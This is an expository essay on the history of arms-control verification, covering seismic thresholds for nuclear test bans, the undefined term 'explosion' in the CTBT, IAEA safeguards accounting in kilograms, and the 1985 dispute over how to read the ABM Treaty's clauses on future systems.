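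In February 1960 the United States proposed a way round the uncertainty, which was to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold a month later. Magnitude was a proxy for the explosive energy, or yield, of the bomb. US experts were apparently converting one into the other with this formula, where *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons:

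*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

On this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave different formulas for the two countries' test sites:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, so magnitude 4.75 means about 10 kilotons.
- The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so magnitude 4.75 means about 2.5 kilotons.

The same number would have allowed the United States to test bombs about four times as powerful as those the Soviet Union could test. Both governments could have kept to the limit exactly and still been treated very unequally, because nobody yet knew how the proxy related to yield in different rock. The limit never took effect. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the prospects for an early agreement disappeared.

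### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections, as the Arms Control Association recounts. He would allow two or three a year. The United States had once asked for 20. By February 1963 it had come down to seven, according to a chronology in Time, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would not go above three. (The figures seven and three also came up that winter in separate talks about unmanned seismic stations.)

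The original figure of 20 had some technical basis, since it was about a fifth of the unidentified events US officials expected on Soviet territory. Newer research had cut the expected number of larger unidentified events to between 10 and 15 a year. Suppose there were 15, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. With the Soviet figure of three inspections a year, they would visit the test site one time in five, and with the American figure of seven, a little under half the time. A government that held one secret test a year for five years would have about a one in three chance of avoiding every visit with three inspections a year, and about a 4 per cent chance with seven. Even a visit might not prove that a test had taken place, because a deep explosion traps its debris underground and inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet to find it.

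Seismologists could estimate these odds, but they could not say which odds were good enough. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studies verification, argues that whether verification is adequate is a political judgment, which technical evidence can limit but not settle. The 1963 dispute fits her argument. Better earthquake counts made a demand for 20 inspections hard to defend, while weak signals from explosions in loose ground made it hard to claim that distant instruments would detect every test. Between those two positions, people chose according to what they feared.

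Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought the country would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that US superiority depended on continued testing, so they had little reason to accept even small risks for the sake of a ban. The Kennedy administration was divided over how many inspections it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and it also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. ADST (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats, adds that Western governments thought weak controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was, an objection that had little to do with seismology.

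Better instruments do not seem to have been enough to end the argument. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, but governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Killian had suggested in 1959 that the United States might settle for banning tests in the atmosphere, which would greatly reduce the need for inspectors and the fear of spying. Eisenhower proposed this to Khrushchev, who rejected it. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without insisting that underground tests stop too. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Negotiators met on 15 July and finished ten days later.

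Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, regard the resulting treaty as the first important formal arms control agreement between the Cold War rivals. Its five short articles provide for no inspections and no control organization. The clause on debris crossing borders came from an earlier Western draft and was meant to stop a government from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it an underground test.

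Ease of detection explains most of the negotiators' choices about which tests to ban, but not the ban on tests in outer space, which a US panel had found in 1962 would be difficult to detect. Governments seem to have accepted weak detection where they had little need to test. They did want to test underground, and the US Joint Chiefs supported the treaty only on condition that an extensive underground programme continued.

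The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the two biggest nuclear powers, though France and China continued for years. It did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The ban addressed fallout, the danger everyone could name, but not the arms race, on which the governments had conflicting interests.

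### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing body of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts. The group, which had no power to negotiate a treaty, worked out how countries might pool their seismic records and tested its methods in international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

Pooling records is hard because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. Analysts must work out which signals at different stations came from the same event before they can locate it or judge what it was. The design for the third trial combined about 20 arrays (clusters of seismometers) with 30 single stations. Seismologists expected it to locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America, significantly better than the denser network negotiators had discussed in 1960.

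Formal talks on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994, under a mandate to use the group's work. By the end of 1995 the negotiators had substantially agreed on the monitoring network, though the draft treaty still contained more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording, according to Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by a British disarmament group. The experts of 1958 had only seven weeks and the records of one explosion, while the group had nearly two decades. For most of that time no treaty depended on the group's findings, so governments had less reason to fight over them. The group's work could not bring about the talks, which had to wait for the end of the Cold War.

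### From four pounds to zero

All five recognized nuclear powers took part in the new talks, and each wanted to protect its weapons programme. Four of them wanted very small nuclear tests to remain allowed, but disagreed about the size limit. They said the tests would help them check that their weapons were safe and reliable.

| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
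| United States | 1.8 kg (4 lb) |
| United Kingdom | 40–50 kg |
| Russia | About 10 tons |
| France | 100–300 tons (reported) |
| China | Officially none; reportedly hundreds of tons if there had to be a threshold |

The highest French figure was more than 160,000 times the American one. The United States had the best instruments and could learn as much from a tiny explosion as the others could from a bigger one, so any limit would favour somebody. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reports that China believed a limit of a few kilograms would benefit only the United States. China refused to accept four pounds as "zero" and proposed to ban any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", mainly to block a low threshold, but it wanted an exemption for nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as construction.

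In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume testing in the Pacific, and protests followed around the world. The US Defense Department was pushing for a threshold as high as 500 tons, but a panel of 14 nuclear and security experts advised the Energy Department that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep the stockpile safe. On 10 August France gave up its demand for a threshold. The next day President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced his support in October.

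The five nuclear powers had been unable to agree on a small yield limit, and setting the limit at zero meant they no longer had to. Most countries without nuclear weapons had wanted zero from the start. Public anger and the advice on stockpiles influenced the decision more than any advance in detection did.

### A ban without a definition

The central obligation came from a text Australia proposed in March 1995. It bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", which is almost the wording of the 1963 treaty. Negotiators in March thought this wording loose enough to permit tiny tests, but after August they read it as banning all of them. The US ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, assured the conference that the new American position required no change to the draft.

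In June, India had proposed a definition that covered any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material with explosives "or other means". This left unclear whether laboratory experiments in laser fusion would be legal, and some negotiators worried that trying to define an explosion could do more harm than good. Support for the Indian text faded once France, the United States and Britain had accepted a zero-yield ban. The finished treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, as British minister Peter Hain confirmed to Parliament in 1999.

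Leaving the term undefined probably made agreement easier. The five powers did not have to draw up a list of permitted experiments, which might have revealed what their laboratories could do and would have given each of them a reason to argue for including its own methods. Other states only had to accept a general ban. India's efforts had also shown how easily a definition could create new ambiguities. But nobody can show that a definition would have prevented a treaty, and the vague wording, which had not settled the earlier dispute over thresholds, worked once the governments had agreed on a threshold of zero.

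Leaving "explosion" undefined led to an argument about what remained legal. Evans (2020), in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT*, concludes from the word's ordinary meaning that the treaty allows computer simulations and **subcritical** experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Many non-nuclear states suspected that countries with advanced laboratories would carry on as before. India rejected the treaty, mainly because it contained no firm commitments to disarm and because China already had nuclear weapons. India's objection blocked consensus in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

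### Allegations of secret tests

According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), all five powers understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. That understanding is not in the treaty's text. In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, claimed that Russia had "probably" carried out very small nuclear tests in the Arctic, but offered no evidence. In 2020 the United States said that China might have done the same at its Lop Nur site, and in 2026 it alleged specifically that China had tested there in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive.

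The American allegations are mainly about what happened, rather than what counts as an explosion, so a definition in the treaty would do little to resolve them. The obstacle is detection. A seismic event of magnitude 3 to 3.5 corresponds to an explosion of 10 to 50 tons at the old Soviet site and 70 to 300 tons in Nevada, if the formulas above hold for such small explosions. An explosion of four pounds, the American threshold, would be far too small to detect, so a treaty with that threshold would have had the same problem as one with a threshold of zero. Larger tests are easier to detect. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) records that about 20 stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, when the network was only 60 per cent complete.

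The theory of decoupling has also come back. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the US government set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot the kind of muffled test it suspects China of conducting.

In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered what he calls the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the military, tests nuclear weapons, and already does so in many ways. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. Some people took Trump to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. The meaning of "equal" is also unclear,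 because it depends on whether Russia and China have carried out tiny explosions. If they have, it might mean tiny US explosions too; if not, the United States already does what they do. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), specialists agreed that full US tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up.

### The treaty's legal status

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has 188 signatures, and *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials blame the United States for the delay.

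Apart from North Korea, which never signed the treaty and tested six times between 2006 and 2017, no country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. The treaty's monitoring network operates provisionally, and the Arms Control Association judges it more effective than the negotiators expected. The association proposes that the nuclear powers adopt voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that they are keeping to the ban. These would have to substitute for short-notice inspections, which the treaty allows only once it is in force.

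## Inspection of nuclear material: a limit stated in kilograms

A test ban applies mainly to governments that already have a bomb, while other agreements try to stop governments from getting the material for one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses accounting and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This system of **safeguards** is probably the best example for people who think international agreements need exact rules, because the inspectors work to a limit stated in kilograms. The first US plan for controlling nuclear material, in 1946, relied partly on a technical claim that scientists had to qualify within two weeks.

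### Safe and dangerous activities in 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, to study how to control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, did the detailed work. One member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

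The board's task was difficult because peaceful and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium, so if a treaty allowed reactors but banned bombs, inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its plutonium. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) quotes the board's conclusion that no system of inspection could offer "any reasonable security" against diversion. The board also feared that a ban would encourage governments to cheat, because each would suspect its rivals of cheating.

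*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, classifies activities by what they make physically possible, regardless of purpose. An activity counts as dangerous if it solves one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. An international authority would have a monopoly on dangerous activities, while countries and companies could carry out the safe ones.

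| Activity | Class in 1946 | The board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Turns the material into weapons |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Safe | No security reason to limit them |
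| Small research reactors | Safe | Too little power to make significant amounts of bomb material |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Two or three years from diversion to a few bombs |

This made violations easy to recognize. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a breach, whatever its owner said it was for. The board called such a mine a "red light". In 1958, Killian similarly suggested that agreed limits on missiles would help observers recognize preparations for an attack.

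The board did not expect its list to last, because the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". It warned that nobody should trust an authority that could not re-examine that line, so the authority would do its own nuclear research.

### Why denaturing failed

Denaturing bomb material means mixing it with another isotope of the same element, which has the same chemistry but a different weight. The board believed that the mixture would still work as reactor fuel but would be unsuitable for a bomb, and that ordinary chemistry could not undo the mixing. Time called this the "heart & soul" of the report because the plan would distribute denatured fuel freely.

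The board had hedged its claim about denaturing by saying that new developments "might alter the situation", but secrecy rules kept the technical facts out of the report, and the public expected too much of the method. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publication, the government released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. In the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they explain that a system based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and that denatured material could in some cases still be used to make a less effective bomb.

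A government could undo the denaturing of uranium in an enrichment plant. The scientists thought that building and using one would take one to three years. A government that already had a plant would need only months. Denatured uranium was therefore safe only if everyone could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

The premise was mistaken for plutonium. Power reactors produce plutonium mixed with isotopes that make a bomb harder to design, and the board had hoped that these would make it useless for weapons. According to Nuclear Policy 101, several of the board's scientific advisers already knew in 1946 that better designs might overcome the problem. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with such reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives the yield as less than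 20 kilotons and notes that the government declassified the main finding only in 1977.

The board was also wrong to think that uranium was scarce enough for one authority to control the mines. Prospectors later found it in many unexpected places.

These errors did not cause the plan to fail. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, said that the public had overestimated denaturing. His version, the **Baruch Plan**, kept the international authority and added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. It was also working hard on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, the year the talks ended.

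The Baruch Plan would have put much tighter limits on nuclear activities than the rules now in force, which allow countries to enrich uranium and extract plutonium under inspection. The plan failed despite its precision because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should disarm or accept inspection first.

### Material as a proxy

The idea of controlling nuclear material survived. The danger is a nuclear explosion, but inspectors need something they can measure before one happens, so they measure plutonium and enriched uranium.

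Nuclear material is a good proxy for the ability to build a bomb because, as the IAEA points out, no nuclear weapon works without it, however much a government's physicists know. The material is also hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and raising that share takes specialized plants. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a government needs a reactor to produce it and a chemical plant to extract it. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material, analyse samples and detect its radiation. Some researchers propose computing power as the counterpart for AI.

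The kilogram figures set how large a loss of material inspectors should be able to detect. They don't cap how much a country may own, so a country may hold tonnes of plutonium for peaceful purposes if it declares the material and lets inspectors account for it.

### The significant quantity

A **significant quantity** is roughly the amount of material from which, in the IAEA's judgement, someone might be able to make a bomb. It allows for losses in manufacturing. The main values are:

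- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more)
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 per cent

The agency keeps part of the denaturing idea in its figures for uranium by treating diluted uranium as less urgent. It makes no such allowance for plutonium and applies the 8 kg figure to almost every mixture of plutonium isotopes, including those from power reactors.

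Inspectors also have to find a loss in time for other governments to respond. The agency's basic **timeliness goals** are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These roughly follow estimates of how long a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts if it had prepared everything else. For plutonium already in metal form, the estimate is seven to ten days, well under the one-month goal.

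The quantities are roughly what an early bomb design required, plus an allowance for losses. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The NPT requires non-nuclear states to accept safeguards but does not include these numbers. The standard safeguards agreement, approved in 1971, calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" without defining either term. Technical advisers worked out the values later in the 1970s. This gives some support to the view that states can agree on a goal and settle the details afterwards, though the governments had already agreed on which materials to watch.

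Critics think the figures are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The agency is short of money, so its member states would argue about the cost as well as the physics. An exact number can stay in use long after experts begin to doubt it, because inspection schedules and budgets depend on it.

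### Eighty kilograms in doubt

At full capacity, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is supposed to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to estimate the plutonium in a tank from the volume and concentration of the liquid. At the end of each period, the accountants calculate the **material unaccounted for**:

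material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent at plants of this kind. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a measure of typical error. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the books will be out by more than 80 kg about one year in three, even when nobody has taken anything. Suppose inspectors set their alarm so that it goes off falsely in only 5 per cent of years. The alarm level is then 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If someone removed 8 kg over the year, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be about twice the alarm level:

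3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

Lyman (2005) reports in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same method in 1990 and got 246 kg for Rokkasho. The IAEA once used this method to set its accounting goals, so it aimed only for what its instruments could achieve. It later dropped that standard. Lyman suspects that the change partly hid how poorly the accounting performed, though others saw it as a move to stricter standards.

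Large gaps have occurred between recorded and measured amounts of plutonium. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the gap had reached about 69 kg. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and brought the gap below 10 kg in 1996. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, before any safety instrument had revealed the leak, but the discrepancy had been growing for about eight months. The European inspectorate responsible for the plant aimed to detect missing material within one month.

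### What inspectors add to the accounts

Because the accounts alone cannot show that 8 kg is missing, inspectors at Rokkasho combine them with other evidence. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) traces much of this approach to a forum of more than 50 specialists that met from 1988 to 1992.

One additional safeguard is to balance the plutonium accounts more often. In a month the plant would handle about 670 kg of plutonium, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be under 7 kg. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the pipes and tanks. A thief could also avoid detection by taking a small amount each month.

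Inspectors also use cameras and seals, which can show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material since the last measurement. Unattended instruments track the liquid through the plant. A laboratory on the site analyses samples, which avoids the delay of shipping them to the agency's main laboratories in Austria.

Inspectors also check that the plant matches its drawings, because an undeclared pipe could carry plutonium past the measuring points. At Rokkasho the agency identified nearly 100 tanks that mattered for safeguards. Inspectors watched the calibration of the more important ones, traced critical pipes before radiation made the rooms inaccessible, and recorded some of the pipework with a laser scanner, but they could not check everything. Johnson and Ehinger report that the data systems were introduced too late in construction, which made them expensive and less effective.

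Seals, cameras and design checks give inspectors extra evidence, so they can reach a reasonable judgement about a plant even though its accounts leave tens of kilograms of material in doubt. That judgement depends partly on how much they trust this evidence, so even the most exact rule in nuclear arms control relies on a decision about what evidence is adequate.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

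All these methods depend on knowing where to look. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings Iraq had not declared. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment.

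Before the crisis, Iraq's accounts for its declared material had been broadly correct but incomplete, leaving out most of what mattered. The agency had concentrated on checking what governments declared, so the kilogram limit was no use for undeclared material.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. The agency could make some changes under existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers, which it set out in the **Additional Protocol** of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which may remain even after a government has removed all its secret material.

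For a state with the protocol in force, the agency can draw the **broader conclusion** that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no sign of diversion, of undeclared processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency bases this judgement on many kinds of information and has no equivalent of the 8 kg figure to test it against. Lyman notes that even the agency's head of safeguards admitted that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site.

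The agency may then inspect declared plants less often. This makes sense if the greatest danger is a secret plant, since a government that wants a bomb may prefer not to take material from a plant monitored by cameras. Lyman objects that declared plants still handle enough plutonium for many bombs, and that terrorists might need only a small amount.

The protocol is voluntary, and safeguards do not cover every country equally. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions covered only the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, and only material in selected facilities in the five recognized nuclear powers.

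### Iran since 2025

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The measurements could not show what the uranium was for. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that month that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The agency also doubted whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material, because Iran had not satisfactorily explained traces of uranium at places it had never declared. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Nineteen members voted for the finding, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against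 it, and eleven abstained.

Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the highly enriched uranium for five months, compared with a basic goal of one month for such material. Once inspectors had lost access, the agency could not determine where the uranium was from cameras, seals and a precise account of past stocks.

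Before the attacks, inspectors had given other governments much of the early warning that the 1946 board wanted, but those governments disagreed about what it meant and how to respond.

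## The 1972 missile defence treaty: a rule for weapons not yet invented

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so safeguards inspectors know which materials to measure. Missile defences don't all depend on a common material. In 1972 they consisted of radars, launchers and interceptor rockets, but engineers were already working on lasers. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote a treaty meant to cover both existing and future defences, and in 1985 the US government announced a new interpretation of the provision on future ones.

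### Why the two countries limited defences

By the 1960s each country relied on being able to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a situation strategists called mutual assured destruction. A country that could stop most of the missiles fired in retaliation might think it could attack safely, and its rival would build more missiles to get through its defences. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, describes the treaty as ratifying this balance of mutual vulnerability. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, similarly told Congress in June 1972 that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles.

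Nixon and Kissinger at first wanted a missile defence. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) recounts that they proposed a 12-site system called Safeguard in 1969, and that the vice president had to break a Senate tie over its funding. In 1971, Kissinger's staff estimated that, in the worst case they considered, a four-site version would save only about ten more US missiles than no defence at all. CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union had scaled back its system around Moscow, probably because a determined attack could defeat it. These defences worked badly, so giving them up was fairly easy, but either government might change its mind if the technology improved.

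Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned missile defences of a whole country but allowed each party two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where its system has been inactive since 1976.

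The limits on radars were just as exact. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a set of clarifications issued with the treaty, defines a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. The limit for electronically steered radars was three million, with listed exceptions. A radar that emitted an average of 30,000 watts from an antenna of 100 square metres would be exactly at the limit.

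### Writing the clauses on future systems

In July 1971 the US negotiators disagreed about whether to ban weapons that nobody had built. One of them, J. Graham Parsons, admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", a science-fiction hero, but sympathized with Pentagon officials who thought it unwise to block new technology. The chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted the ban to cover every conceivable system. Kissinger preferred to put off the question, because future systems would not be a practical problem until the 1980s.

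Nixon settled the matter in August by telling the delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing or deploying any mobile or space-based missile defence, whatever its technology, and a ban on deploying new kinds of fixed defence on land. Testing fixed land-based lasers would stay legal because the United States was interested in them. Nixon also told the delegation not to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to that interest.

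Three passages of the treaty deal with future systems. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and adds "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Soviet negotiators had wanted a list of components, worried that a purely functional definition might cover their air-defence missiles. The Americans had wanted a definition by function, and their chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, worried that a list alone would leave a country free to build a defence out of something else. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, reports that the words "currently consisting of" joined the two approaches in December 1971.

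Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The US draft had also named "other devices" that could do the work of interceptors, launchers and radars. The Soviet side proposed a shorter text. When the Americans asked about it on 15 September 1971, the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, agreed that it covered "any type of present or future components". The Americans then dropped their phrase, so Karpov's assurance appeared only in the secret negotiating record.

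Agreed Statement D deals with ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future". The two countries would have to discuss specific limits on these systems in a joint commission and agree to them as amendments to the treaty. If one country invented a laser defence fixed on land, for example, it could not deploy the laser until both had agreed on limits. The drafters knew too little about such weapons to set numerical limits, so they wrote a procedural rule and banned deployment in the meantime.

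| Type of defence | Development and testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed within the limits on sites and numbers |
| Fixed on land, new technology | Allowed at test ranges | Banned until the parties agree on limits |
| Mobile or in space, 1972 technology | Banned | Banned |
| Mobile or in space, new technology | Disputed from 1985 | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |

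### The dispute of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the **Strategic Defense Initiative** (SDI), to find out whether new technology could protect the United States from missiles. Some of its designs placed lasers or particle beams in space. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (McFarlane, 1985), national security adviser Robert McFarlane told Reagan that a new interpretation of the treaty had emerged while officials were examining the legal limits on SDI research. McFarlane had already announced the interpretation on television on 6 October 1985.

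Under the **narrow reading**, which both governments had followed until then, Article V banned the development and testing of all space-based defences. Under the **broad reading**, Article V covered only the kinds of components listed in Article II, so the United States could develop and test a laser in space as long as it did not deploy one.

The best textual argument for the broad reading is that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article V already covered new technology. In *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) also observe that the drafters mentioned development and testing elsewhere when they meant to ban them, but did not mention them in Statement D.

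Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Statement D uses the term "ABM systems" for future devices, so the term must include them in Article V too. They also argued that the word "currently" would be pointless if the list in Article II were complete. On this reading, Statement D still had a use, because it restricted new systems fixed on land, which Article V does not mention. Harbour adds that the comma before "currently consisting of" marks the list as extra information, but this is weak evidence because the treaty's Russian text is equally authentic.

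Both sides could find support in the negotiating record. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that Senator Pete Wilson, who had spent six hours reading the record, said US negotiators had sought the narrow ban, failed to get it, and then told the Senate they had succeeded. Soviet delegates did keep objecting to limits on future systems after Karpov's assurance. Harbour attributes this to their not yet having accepted limits on fixed land-based lasers, which they did only in February 1972. Wilson's account is hard to reconcile with Karpov's assurance, because Karpov was the senior Soviet official handling Article V and gave it in a formal session.

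Later statements favour the narrow reading. Holmes and Weinrod cite a letter to Congress in which Secretary of State William Rogers said only that the treaty would prevent the deployment of new systems, but this does not imply that testing them in space was legal. General Bruce Palmer told senators in 1972 that the army could study futuristic systems "as long as they are fixed and land-based". US government reports to Congress from 1979 to 1985 applied the ban to new technology, as did a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, in 1983. Neither country tested new systems in space, but this is weaker evidence because neither could easily have done so.

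The narrow reading is therefore much better supported. The US delegation could probably have prevented the dispute by insisting on the words "other devices" in Article V. The record is also confusing because each delegation was trying to learn about the other's laser research without revealing its own.

The broad reading also threatened to weaken an American complaint about a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose that Agreed Statement F exempts from the limit on radar potential. Paul Nitze had helped to negotiate the treaty and considered the legal question ambiguous. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, he pointed out in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the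 President and Secretary of State* that the US case against the radar depended on reading this exemption in the light of the whole treaty. If the United States read Statement D word by word, it could hardly object when the Soviet Union did the same with Statement F.

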